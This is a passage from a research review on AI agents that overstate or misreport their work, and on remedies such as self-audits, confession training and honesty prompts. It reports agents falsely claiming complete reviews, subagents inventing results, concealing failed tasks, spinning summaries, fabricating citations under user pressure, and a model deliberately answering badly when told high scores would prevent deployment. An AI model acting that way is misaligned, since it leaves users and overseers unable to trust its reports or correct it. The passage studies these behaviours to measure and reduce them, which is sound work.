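The best recent agents made far fewer mistakes of this kind. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, and none of its papers failed a check on whether the paper matched the code. Six of the nine agents, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, had no papers that passed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so the grading may have been biased in its favour. But when Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the papers, it also found the fewest faults in those by OpenAI's agents.

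### Two projects without misrepresented results

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found much less misreporting in two longer projects. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

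Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents had started with more marketable claims, but when their experiments failed, they dropped those claims and reported negative results instead. Before the projects began, 7 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would cherry-pick results or keep trying analyses until one looked significant.

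The main agent in each project could delegate parts of the work to helper agents, called subagents. In five cases a subagent invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check its subagents' work, and it caught all five before they reached the final papers. Nobody ran the projects without that instruction, so it isn't clear how much it helped. The agents also had access to several AI reviewers, which may have discouraged inflated claims.

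The final papers still contained overclaims, and the reviewers rejected both, partly because the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. One agent had to find a way to detect changes in a model's input data. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers, called this overgeneralization from a negative result "a huge leap". As in the null trials, the results were more reliable than the conclusions.

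The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions, so they may have been harsher than usual. Two projects can't establish how often agents misreport their work, but they show that an agent can complete days of research without misrepresenting its data, at least when it has to check its helpers.

### Why agents overstate their work

The most common explanation is training on graded answers, which Peters and Chin-Yee also suggested as a cause of chatbots' broad summaries. A grader who sees only the final report can't tell a complete review from a convincing false claim of one, and may mark down a report that admits a gap. Trehan and Chopra suspect that rewards for agreeable answers produced the excessive optimism they saw, and Smyth and colleagues suggest a similar cause for false claims of complete reviews.

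In a second version of this explanation, Smyth and colleagues suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that models nearly always did what they reported. Training would then never have penalised a false report, and the fault would appear only later, on more tedious work. Both versions predict the same behaviour in these experiments, so the results can't distinguish them.

None of these studies tested the training explanation directly. That would require training two copies of a model identically except that only one copy's grader had access to the logs. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI reduced the problem by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Yet three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released later,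 gave misleading reports on 94% of their incomplete reviews. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not make it admit that it skipped some files.

A second explanation is that agents write from progress notes instead of the original logs. Trehan and Chopra traced some false reports of success to an evaluating agent that had read summary files written during the experiments but never looked at the raw output. Any exaggeration in the summaries would then carry over into the evaluation. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by having agents write up the same experiment once from notes and once from logs.

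An experiment by Smyth and colleagues comes closer to a test. In 1,200 further runs with six models, they either required or prohibited the use of subagents. An agent that delegates has to rely partly on what its subagents report. With Claude models, requiring subagents made misleading reports on incomplete reviews more common. With GPT models, the rate was at or near 100% either way. Second-hand information may therefore make the problem worse, but agents also mislead users about work they did entirely themselves. The comparison is imperfect because agents with subagents opened more files, so the reviews that remained incomplete may have differed between the two conditions.

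Lost context is a third possible cause. When the earlier steps of a long project no longer fit in the context window, the software replaces them with a shorter summary. Trehan and Chopra saw agents forget settings and decisions from earlier in a project. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, describes how one false claim grew among agents that shared a group chat. The agents had built a tool that checked who qualifies for benefits, and a charity had declined to use it. One agent told the others that the refusal counted as "social proof", and dozens of emails later, another wrote that the charity had validated the tool and was deploying it globally.

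But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because the second agent's memory file still recorded the refusal. Agents in the file reviews also made false claims, even though all the files fit in the context window.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested the related idea that longer runs lead to less accurate papers. Papers from longer runs did have lower integrity scores (a correlation of −0.37), but the association disappeared once they controlled for the agent and the problem. Some agents take longer and make more mistakes. This is evidence against run length as a cause, but weaker evidence against lost context, since an agent may spend hours waiting for a calculation without reading or writing anything.

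Agents may also report what they planned to do instead of what they did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of basic actions, such as reading, editing or running a command. When an agent followed its plan, its report matched the log well. The further it departed from the plan, the more closely its report resembled the plan than the log (a correlation of 0.55).

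Part of that correlation could come from the method, because the same log is used in both measures. A log with an unusual mix of actions will match both the plan and the report poorly. Adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences made little difference, but doesn't rule this out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not settle on a cause.

### A model's own work and the same work by others

None of these studies compares how a model describes its own work with how it describes identical work by another agent. They show that agents overstate their own work, but not whether they would overstate another agent's work as much. A researcher could test this by giving a model the same log twice, once labelled as its own and once as another agent's, and counting the overclaims in each report.

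The closest evidence is about how AI models judge papers. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded the 30 papers from Into the Unknown, it was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra, most of all towards Anthropic's agents. The share of integrity checks it marked as failed was lower than GPT-6 Astra's by 8.6 percentage points for Anthropic's agents, 3.8 for the agents built on open-weight models (which anyone can download), and 2.2 for OpenAI's.

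This pattern would fit a model that favours its own family, but the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). OpenAI's agents also had little room to improve, since GPT-6 Astra had initially failed them on only 3.5% of the checks. Most of Anthropic's agents were different models from the judge, so even a clear difference would have shown favouritism towards a developer's models rather than a model's own work.

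## Asking a model to check its own claims

The simplest remedy for spin is to ask a model to list the overclaims in its own text and fix them. That request combines four steps, and a model can do well at one and fail at another:

- **Finding:** recognising that a particular claim goes beyond the evidence.
- **Listing:** picking all such claims out of a whole text, without adding sound ones just because the user asked for a list.
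- **Revising:** rewriting the text so that it no longer makes those claims.
- **Leaving sound claims alone:** keeping everything the evidence supports at its original strength.

Early research on self-correction was discouraging. According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes a later finding that models miss errors in their own output that they can correct in text from elsewhere.

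Three experiments from the second half of 2026 test parts of the request on claims about research, but none tests all four steps.

### Checking cited papers one at a time

Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, studied what models tell researchers who ask whether anyone has already answered a research question. The overclaims here are about earlier papers, as when a model says that a paper has mostly answered the question but the paper studied something else.

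The main test used 40 questions from papers accepted at a 2026 conference on language models. The papers appeared after the models were trained, and Zyskind kept them out of the search results. Therefore, as far as the conference's reviewers could tell, the correct answer was always that the question was still open.

Six models each responded to every question twice, in separate sessions. In one session, the model wrote an ordinary answer to a researcher about to start a project. In the other, it judged whether someone had already studied the question, giving only a YES or NO and the probability that someone had. The model received the papers it had found for its ordinary answer when making this judgment, so both responses were based on the same evidence.

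Two other models then labelled each ordinary answer. An answer counted as calling the question open only if its description of earlier work was consistent with the question being open. GPT-6 Astra judged 98% of the questions to be open but plainly said so in only 8% of its ordinary answers. For the other five models, the gap between these two percentages ranged from 30 to 62 points.

One research question was whether a model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they would share. Asked whether this had already been studied, GPT-6 Sol began its ordinary answer with "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open". In a separate judgment, it answered NO and gave a 30% probability of earlier study. The paper it cited had tested other privacy settings and used a much longer history of each person's decisions.

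Zyskind also built questions at a known distance from published work to test whether models could recognise such overstatements. For each one, Zyskind took a question that a real paper had answered and changed one core part (the task, method, outcome or study design), changed two parts, or moved the question to a distant field.

Some answers included the claim that a cited paper had answered the new question completely or in all but one core part. Zyskind counted such a claim as wrong if an independent check found that the paper differed from the question in several core parts. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 then checked the papers behind their own claims, nearly always using the full text. They rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims (87%) and kept 230 of 245 correct ones (94%).

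Results for wrong claims were similar on the conference questions, where 34 of the 43 claims of a close match were wrong and the models rejected 31 of those 34. When Zyskind gave every model the same papers, the models rejected 21 of 26 wrong claims but kept only 9 of 12 correct ones. Twelve correct claims are too few to estimate a rate, but models could reject a larger share of correct claims on real questions than on constructed ones.

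A more basic weakness is that GPT-6 Astra, one of the six models tested, did the independent checks. So a "wrong" claim is one that Astra disagreed with after examining the paper without seeing the answer. Leaving out Astra's answers made little difference on the conference questions, where the other models rejected 25 of 28 wrong claims. But no people graded the papers, so if models misread papers in similar ways, their shared mistakes would count as correct.

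In the experiment, the models did well at identifying overclaims and at leaving sound claims alone. The experiment didn't test whether they could list the overclaims in their answers, because other models had already picked out what each answer claimed about each paper.

The checks also differed from the ordinary answers in several ways at once, since they took place in a new session, dealt with one paper at a time and used a fixed scale. Access to the full text mattered. When Zyskind used the checks to correct Astra's answers to the conference questions, 92% of the answers plainly called the question open if Astra had checked full texts, compared with 62% if it had checked only abstracts. In a separate test, Astra dropped about a quarter of the papers that did answer the question when it checked only abstracts, and none when it checked full texts.

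### Why rebuilding the answer worked

Zyskind tried two ways of getting the separate judgment into the answer. One was to tell the model to state its judgment first and then answer as usual. The other was to replace the model's final answer with a fixed template. The template gave the separate judgment, then what the closest paper left unanswered according to the model's own check of it, and then the other papers as related work.

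When Astra used its original search results, its share of plain answers rose from 8% to 95% under the template. The table shows the results when all six models received the same papers.

| Model | Judged the question open | Ordinary answer plainly says so | Rebuilt answer plainly says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 30% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 57% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 72% | 95% |
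| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 75% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85% | 42% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 82% | 38% | 82% |
| **All six** | **92%** | **52%** | **92%** |

Telling the models to state their judgment first raised the overall figure only from 52% to 63%. They mostly followed the instruction, and the opening agreed with the separate judgment in 91% of answers. But in the paragraphs that followed, they still described earlier papers as having done much of the work. Even without the instruction, most of the wrong claims about close matches (58% to 90%, depending on the model) appeared in answers where the model acknowledged that the question was open.

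The template worked because it replaced those descriptions, but its design guaranteed part of that success. It prints whatever the model judged, including its mistakes, so the last column matches the first exactly. Claude Fable 5.1 misjudged 18% of the questions, and the rebuilt answers repeated those errors. Every conference question was open, so a template that always said "nobody has studied this" would have scored 100% on them.

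A fairer test used 30 open questions and 30 that earlier papers had answered. The template raised the share of answers that plainly gave the correct status (open or answered) from 47% to 88% for Astra and from 68% to 95% for Sonnet. It therefore did more than lead the models to call every question open.

On the same 60 questions, Zyskind got almost as good a result without any self-check, simply by rewording the request to ask which published studies had addressed the question and what they found. Astra then plainly gave the correct status in 85% of its answers and Sonnet in 90%. Asking whether the question was "novel" had the opposite effect on open questions, widening the gap between judgment and answer to 98 points for Astra and 82 for Sonnet. Users may therefore get much of the benefit of a self-check by asking a more neutral question.

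The models also answered less clearly when they had a closely related paper. When Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the topic, the share of hedged answers to open questions fell from 61% to 33%. The models changed their judgments much less, calling 97% of the questions open with the closest paper and 91% without it.

More capable models still had this problem. Across 22 models, higher scores on a general benchmark correlated with more accurate judgments of the questions (0.65), but also with larger gaps between those judgments and the models' answers (0.81). Similarly, in the experiment with spun cancer abstracts, models that recognised spin still rated the treatments too highly.

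It is less clear that the rebuilt answers would change what researchers do. Zyskind tested this without human researchers, by having other models play the part of a researcher deciding whether to pursue the project. With one pair of models, the share that advised explaining what the project adds to earlier work barely changed, from 52% to 49%. With another pair, it fell from 70% to 39%.

### Overclaims that survive an audit

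*ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) tested self-checking on whole papers. The system uses 30 specialised agents to turn a folder of code and results into a finished paper. In its standard setup, versions of Claude both write and check the paper, in separate sessions.

Before writing begins, one agent lists the claims that the paper may make, with the scope, evidence and strength of each. Once a draft exists, another agent audits it by comparing each claim with the evidence. The writing agents must change every sentence that the auditor flags.

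Nguyen and Bagci first tested the auditor on overclaims they had planted. They took a finished paper about training classifiers on mislabelled data and rewrote six claims to go beyond the evidence. In one, "not significant at 20% noise" became "significant at every noise rate". Another originally said that the study had not compared its method with rival methods, and they changed it to say that the method outperformed them. The auditor found all six overclaims in each of three runs. It also checked 19 untouched claims in each run and raised two false alarms across the three runs.

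This result is weaker than it looks. Six out of six is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 54%, and all six claims came from the same paper. Some of the edits were also very obvious. One produced a sentence in which two changes were "significant improvements" and both confidence intervals included zero. This is close to a contradiction, so the auditor could have flagged it without looking at the data. The false-alarm rate is probably an underestimate, because the auditor had already passed the unedited claims in an earlier run.

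The errors that agents make by themselves were harder to catch. Two people audited five finished papers by hand, two from ScientistCrew and three from a single agent. They found only one error in 618 numbers, a p-value that the results didn't reproduce. The main problem was overreach. They found that 5 of 178 claim sentences claimed more than the study had tested, not counting one sentence on which they disagreed.

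One of ScientistCrew's papers, for example, began its abstract with "Label noise lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers". The study tested only one linear classifier, logistic regression. Another paper stated that a score "does not improve", which was true on average but false in one setting in its table.

ScientistCrew's auditor passed the sentence about linear classifiers because the ledger contained a narrower supported claim, about logistic regression. The same auditor flagged the sentence when it read the finished paper without the ledger. A list of approved claims can make an audit worse if the auditor checks a claim's subject but not its scope.

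The hand audit is also the study's only evidence on whether the full process of auditing and revising reduces overclaims. On the two tasks that both systems attempted, the raters found overreach in 3 of 86 claim sentences by ScientistCrew and 2 of 64 by the single agent. These counts show no sign of a benefit, although ScientistCrew generated about ninety times as much text as the single agent. Two papers from each system are too few to establish that the systems overclaim equally often.

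### Listing what a study did not test

Nguyen and Bagci responded by changing the auditor's task. The auditor now starts by listing the broader categories that a reader might assume the study covered but that it didn't test. One entry is "linear classifiers", with a note that the study tested only logistic regression. The auditor must then give a verdict on every sentence that uses one of these terms or a universal word such as "every" or "all". A simple program can also search the text for the listed terms without a model.

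| Check | Overreaching sentences caught (of 5) | Accepted sentences flagged (of 173) |
|---|---|---|
| Original auditor | 3 | 24 |
| Auditor that lists what was not tested | 4 | 21 |
| Program that searches for the listed terms | 2 | 12 |

Nguyen and Bagci wrote the new rules after seeing which sentences human raters had labelled as overreach, then tested the rules on the same sentences. Their example of an untested category is the one the raters had caught in the abstract about linear classifiers. The rules were bound to suit these five papers and may do worse on new ones.

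The improvement was also tiny, with one more overreaching sentence caught and three fewer accepted sentences flagged. Nguyen and Bagci acknowledge that the comparison shows the direction of the effect rather than its size, but a difference of one sentence leaves even the direction uncertain.

Most of the flags from both auditors were false alarms (24 of 27 from the original and 21 of 25 from the new one). A writer who weakened every sentence the new auditor flagged would weaken about five sound claims for every overclaim corrected. Some of those sound claims might deserve softer wording anyway. One flagged sentence, "heavier noise worsens both kinds of error", was based on a study with only two levels of noise. But people had accepted the sentence, and a summary that qualified every such statement would be tedious to read.

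The auditor tests measure whether an auditor finds unsound claims and leaves sound ones alone. They come closer than Zyskind's experiment to testing whether a model can list the problems in a text, because the auditor has to go through a whole paper and decide what to flag. They don't measure whether revision improves the text.

The idea is still worth testing properly, because it replaces a vague question about whether a claim is too strong with a search for particular words. In the dulaglutide trial that Peters and Chin-Yee used, patients took the drug for 26 weeks, so a list of what the trial didn't test would include long-term safety. That would draw attention to LLaMA's description of the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option". But the search will miss an overclaim if its category isn't on the list or the writer uses a different word for it.

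### When the user asks for polish

Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026), in *Paper Pilot*, tested how models revise text that is already suitably cautious. They wrote three paragraphs with hedged claims and made-up data. They then had GPT-4o mini revise each paragraph ten times and GPT-5.2 five times, asking the models to make it "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal".

A program counted a revision as drifting if it added a number that the data didn't support, added promotional or comparative words such as "dramatically" or "outperforms", or removed hedges. In half of the tests, the prompt also required the revision to stay within the supplied evidence.

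| Model and prompt | Revisions that drifted | Promotional or comparative words added | Hedges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, no rules | 30 of 30 (100%) | 54 | 96 |
| GPT-4o mini, evidence rules | 19 of 30 (63%) | 0 | 29 |
| GPT-5.2, no rules | 15 of 15 (100%) | 2 | 55 |
| GPT-5.2, evidence rules | 9 of 15 (60%) | 0 | 11 |

Without the rules, all 45 revisions drifted. GPT-5.2 removed more hedges per paragraph than GPT-4o mini did but added almost no promotional words, so a reader looking only for those would have missed most of GPT-5.2's changes.

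The drop to 60–63% understates how much the rules helped, because a revision counted as drifting if it lost even one hedge. The number of hedges removed fell by 70% for GPT-4o mini and 80% for GPT-5.2. All of the remaining drift came from lost hedges.

All 90 revisions are of the same three paragraphs, so they are weak evidence of how often drift occurs in other texts. Asking for "compelling" prose also encouraged stronger claims, and asking for grammar corrections might do less harm. Counting words is also a crude measure, because changing "may possibly suggest" to "may suggest" removes a hedge but hardly changes the claim. Jha and colleagues call the results preliminary, and both models are old by the standards of late 2026.

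This experiment tests only whether rules can prevent new overclaims when a model revises a text. It does not test whether a model can find, list or remove existing ones, or whether it leaves sound claims at full strength, since a revision full of needless caveats would have passed. The results do suggest that the order of requests matters, because if a user has a model remove its overclaims and then asks for livelier prose, some of them may return.

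In another experiment, Jha and colleagues tested whether models flagged missing evidence when writing literature reviews from a supplied set of real papers. Each review had to cover two subtopics that the papers didn't support, so each prompt was tested on 90 gaps. Without rules telling them to mark missing evidence, the models flagged none of the gaps. GPT-4o mini wrote confident text without citations, while about a quarter of the citations in GPT-5.2's reviews were fabricated. With the rules, the models flagged 88 of the 90 gaps.

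This kind of listing is easier than listing overclaims. The models had to identify missing sources, whereas an overclaim often has a source that supports a weaker version of it. The rules also applied during writing, so the models didn't have to look for errors in finished text.

User pressure could undo the benefit. In another test, the user replied that the editor wouldn't accept placeholders and asked for real citations. GPT-4o mini then filled 26 of 36 gaps with fabricated citations or papers from outside the supplied set. GPT-5.2 did so for only 2 of 24 gaps and usually asked the user for more papers.

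### The cost to sound claims

A review can correct many errors and still achieve little if it introduces almost as many. In *SIRIS* (2026), 13 models judged whether errors in a simulation invalidated a recommendation based on it, then reviewed their own judgments. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 judgments and made 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 new errors, a net gain of only two. These judgments concerned simulations rather than claims in summaries, but they show why a study of self-review should count new errors as well as corrections.

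Grading the strength of claims can also make a system too cautious. *CalBrief* (2026) tested this on 96 takeaways from 16 sets of scientific papers. A pipeline that explicitly graded how strongly the evidence supported each takeaway was systematically too conservative, and the same models did better when asked directly. Most of the drop in performance came from giving the models more labels to choose from.

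A text can also become less useful without containing anything false. One of ScientistCrew's papers compared methods for outlining objects in images. It reported its weak main result accurately, but the abstract focused on statistical testing and left out the plainest finding. With only 25 labelled images, every method that reused a fixed, previously trained model beat both methods that retrained one. An audit for overclaims wouldn't detect this omission because it checks only what the text claims.

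### No direct test of the plain request

No published randomized experiment appears to have tested whether simply asking a model to list and fix the overclaims in its research summaries reduces the number that people then count. *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce 'spin' in biomedical literature* describes a similar randomized trial with human authors, in which an editorial intervention had no significant effect.

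The closest precedent for models is *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023), an older study that wasn't randomized. The researchers had GPT-4 summarize sets of eight abstracts, then asked it to identify the false claims in each summary and revise it. After revision, their automatic checker detected an average of 2.13 unsupported claims per summary, up from 1.55.

Self-critique worked better when the model judged each sentence separately against the abstracts it cited, then used the resulting criticisms to revise the summary. This lowered GPT-4's average from 1.26 to 0.69 and the averages for the three other models by 21% to 38%.

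The contrast is suggestive but not conclusive. The two tests start from different averages for GPT-4, and George and Stuhlmüller don't explain why. They also used essentially the same method to criticise the summaries and to score the revisions, which gave the sentence-by-sentence approach an advantage. When they checked about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 66% of the "unsupported" ones. Some of the unsupported claims exaggerated a paper's findings, but others were plain errors, such as citing two abstracts when only one supported the statement.

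In another of their tests, ChatGPT had to tell accurate summaries from ones with a planted error. It was right 71.2% of the time when it checked each claim in a separate prompt, and 63.3% when it wrote out and checked all the claims in one reply. This fits Zyskind's finding that models check claims well when they take one paper at a time, and it is a reason to doubt the plain request, which asks for everything at once.

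Even if the plain request helped, the list might not be the reason. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared several ways of revising answers to 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Models improved as much when they just rewrote their answers as when they criticised them first. Another self-critique prompt scored 8 points lower, so the wording of the prompt also mattered. Short factual answers differ from research summaries, but the result shows that a test of self-critique needs a comparison group where the model rewrites the text without looking for faults.

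Access to the evidence needs a comparison too, since Singha Roy and colleagues found that revising reports without new material hardly improved them. A good trial could therefore start with one set of summaries and make four copies of each:

- The first copy stays as it is.
- The model rewrites the second without any mention of overclaims.
- The model receives the plain request for the third.
- The model receives the same request for the fourth, along with the full article.

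Using copies of the same summaries would ensure that differences between the groups came from the instructions and the material. Coders who didn't know which version they were reading would count the overclaims each revision removed, the new ones it introduced and the sound claims it weakened.

Such a trial wouldn't need to be large. If the request lowered the share of summaries containing spin from 35% to 20%, a trial with about 140 different summaries in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using copies of the same summaries in both groups would usually reduce the number needed.

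## Asking for a separate admission of faults

A model can be asked to report the faults in its text separately, leaving the text unchanged, whereas an audit is meant to improve the text. Researchers have tested whether models admit to breaking instructions, taking shortcuts and concealing failures, but apparently not whether they admit to overclaiming in research summaries, so the results apply to spin only by analogy.

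### How confessions work

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for training a model to report its own faults. The model first answers the user as usual. It is then asked for a confession, a separate statement in which it lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including unstated ones. It judges whether the answer followed each one and notes anything it was unsure about.

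During training, the answer and the confession receive separate rewards. The answer's reward depends on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and style, while the confession's depends only on honesty. Because the confession's reward doesn't affect the answer's, a model that cheats isn't penalized for admitting it. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way, asking for a confession about a quarter of the time, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*.

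In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between exactly 12 and 18 words. The model didn't meet these word counts, but it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as though it had. In its confession, it wrote that it had not met them.

A model might learn to cheat on the confession too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward for the confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. Faking is then more likely to earn the reward for the task. A false denial in the confession might also fool the grader half the time, but the model can easily prove that it cheated by pointing to the fake code, so admitting it should earn the confession reward more often.

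OpenAI tested this argument by training the model with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. The model's answers fooled the grader more and more often, but its confessions became more accurate, even though the same grader scored them. The model eventually confessed to nearly all of its failures.

The argument is less convincing when the confession reports no problem. In *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a LessWrong user objects that checking such a confession is as hard as checking the answer itself. This also applies to spin, because a grader that can't detect when a claim is too strong can't verify the statement "I made no overclaims".

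### How often the model confessed

On average across OpenAI's tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of runs. That total includes runs in which the model had nothing to confess, so the share of failures it didn't confess depends on how often it broke instructions. This share would be about 9% if the model broke them in half of the runs, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

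OpenAI's tests for hallucination, in which a model states invented facts, show how much this matters. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives three of the figures below, and Analytics Vidhya's *How Confessions Can Keep Language Models Honest?* (2025) gives the share of unconfessed hallucinations.

| Share of all runs | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contained a hallucination | 39.2% | 7.6% |
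| Answer contained no hallucination | 11.0% | 42.2% |

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives 2.9% instead of 7.6%, but its four figures then add up to only 95.3%. Analytics Vidhya reports 2.9% for a different group of tests, so the two figures probably got mixed up.

The 7.6% amounts to 16% of the answers that contained a hallucination. The model also confessed to hallucinating in 21% of the answers that contained none, and about 22% of its confessions were false alarms. A reader who discarded every answer with a confession would lose many good ones.

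How often the model confessed also varied between tests. In 11 of the 12, it confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved, which is a low bar, and in the other it confessed less than half the time.

OpenAI attributes almost all missed confessions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A small independent experiment by the blogger abhishuoza fits this explanation. Models without confession training had been failing to check their work on a word-count task, and most of their incorrect confessions disappeared when they had to number every word before reporting.

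abhishuoza also gave confession training to Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than OpenAI's, and its confessions became more honest. But a program that counted the words correctly scored those confessions, so the experiment didn't test whether honesty develops under a grader the model can fool. The honesty also had limits. It survived prompts saying that a reviewer liked confident answers or that failures would count against the model, but when the prompt ordered the model to claim full compliance, it confessed honestly to only about 3% of its failures.

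Barak and colleagues compared a newer version of OpenAI's model before and after confession training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the instruction it had broken, rather than say it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. In one test that showed an apparent decline, the model had been told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In most of the missed cases, it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly give that reason.

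### An honest confession beside a spun summary

A confession doesn't change the answer it describes. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour rather than prevent it, and found that the model would confess to things it had hidden in its main answer.

Suppose a model writes the invented breast cancer summary from the coding example, then adds a separate admission that the trial doesn't support the claim that treatment A "slows the disease". A doctor who reads both texts is warned about the claim. But if a colleague pastes only the summary into a patient leaflet, the leaflet contains all of the summary's spin and no warning.

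Confession training might still affect the main answer indirectly, because the same parameters produce both texts. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes preventing this by training the self-reports in a separate set of parameters, which stays off while the model writes its main answer. This protects the model's performance, but it also means that learning to report faults can't make the main answer more honest.

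Spin may also be harder to confess than a broken rule such as a word limit, because deciding how strong a claim the evidence supports takes judgement, and OpenAI's model mostly failed to confess faults it hadn't noticed. A model that faithfully summarised a spun abstract could honestly report that it had followed every instruction. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may confess honestly only to what people think to ask about, so a request for a confession about a summary should probably ask about overclaims and omissions by name.

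Some definitions of honesty exclude most spin. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an "honesty bug" as an explicit claim that conflicts with the model's own judgement at the time. To keep the boundary clear, the definition excludes omissions, implied claims and differences in confidence. A summary that omitted a null primary outcome would pass such a test, and so would an overclaim the model judged sound.

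### Telling the model to be honest in the report itself

Three studies instead measured whether asking for honesty changes the main report. In *Language Models Are "Insecure" Reporters*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked models to report on logs of an agent's work that contained a serious flaw, then added the sentence "Be honest in your response." Rocchia (2026) reports in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* that this sentence substantially increased disclosure of the flaws in most of the team's eight scenarios.

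The exception was a scenario in which the log contained a database query, then a broader query whose results never arrived. The user asked a question that only the broader query could answer, so an honest report would have stated that the answer wasn't available yet. GPT-5.5 did this in 0 of 200 reports, with or without the instruction.

But the instruction did change what GPT-5.5 wrote. Without it, 59% of the reports did not mention the missing data, and the other 41% mentioned it but still answered from the narrower query. With it, 98% mentioned the missing data and still answered. These reports resemble an abstract that acknowledges a null primary outcome but recommends the treatment anyway. A careful reader can find the fact that undermines the conclusion, but the conclusion still goes beyond the evidence.

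When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 directly whether any query had left data missing, it identified the gap in every log.

More specific instructions have also reduced concealment without ending it. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents tasks they couldn't complete, for example because their file-reading tools were disabled. Many agents guessed an answer and didn't mention the failure. Guo and colleagues then told three models from 2025 not to guess or simulate results and to report anything that went wrong. The concealment rate fell from 64% to 25% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5, and from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2.

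Some tasks required a fixed answer format, such as choosing one of several options, which left little room to admit a problem. When Guo and colleagues dropped this requirement, DeepSeek's rate of concealment fell from 88% to 48%, and the other two models' rates fell by 23 and 35 percentage points. A request for a one-sentence summary might also leave little room for caveats, though the study didn't test summaries.

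Only hinting at disclosure in a prompt may be less effective than asking for it directly. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to explain how they had decided what their file reviews would cover, and most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

### Requiring a record of open items

Rocchia repeated the missing-data scenario with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to see whether a structured record would reveal more than ordinary prose. After its report, the model had to add a record that listed its findings and either listed any unresolved items or declared that nothing remained open. A shorter version had space only for findings. Rocchia tested each version of the prompt on the same 100 logs, and Claude Opus classified the reports.

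| How the report treated the missing data | Plain request | "Be honest" | Findings-only record | Record with open items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left it out | 73 | 9 | 78 | 70 |
| Mentioned it but answered anyway | 25 | 83 | 18 | 26 |
| Said it could not answer | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The honesty instruction raised the number of reports that mentioned the missing data from 27 to 91. The record with open items raised it only to 30. These counts are fairly reliable, because Rocchia checked 48 cases by hand and agreed with Claude in 46 of them on whether the report mentioned the missing data. The bottom row is less reliable, because Rocchia checked 15 of the reports Claude had put in it and confirmed only 11.

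The record disclosed the gap no more often than the prose. It stated that the query had never returned in 30 cases, the same 30 in which the prose mentioned this. In 70 cases, it stated that nothing remained open. The findings-only record was worse than the prose, stating the gap in only 6 of the 22 cases where the accompanying report mentioned it.

Neither kind of request produced false alarms. Rocchia also made a version of each log in which the second query returned its results, and Claude found no false claims of missing data in the 400 reports on these versions. The honesty instruction therefore didn't work by making the model report missing data indiscriminately.

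The result comes from one model and one scenario. Rocchia also developed the tool that the record format comes from, though this would more likely bias the study towards finding that the record helped. The model wrote the report and the record in a single reply, so it may have copied the record from the report. OpenAI's confessions differ in at least two ways. The model writes them in a separate step, and it has been trained to make them honest. Rocchia's experiment can't show which difference matters, or whether asking for the record afterwards would have helped.

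A model's statement that nothing remains open is therefore weak evidence. Rocchia suggests checking it against something observable, such as queries in the log that returned no results. For a research summary, the equivalent would be to check the full article for the primary outcome and the harms, regardless of which omissions, if any, the model lists.

### Whether admissions survive further training

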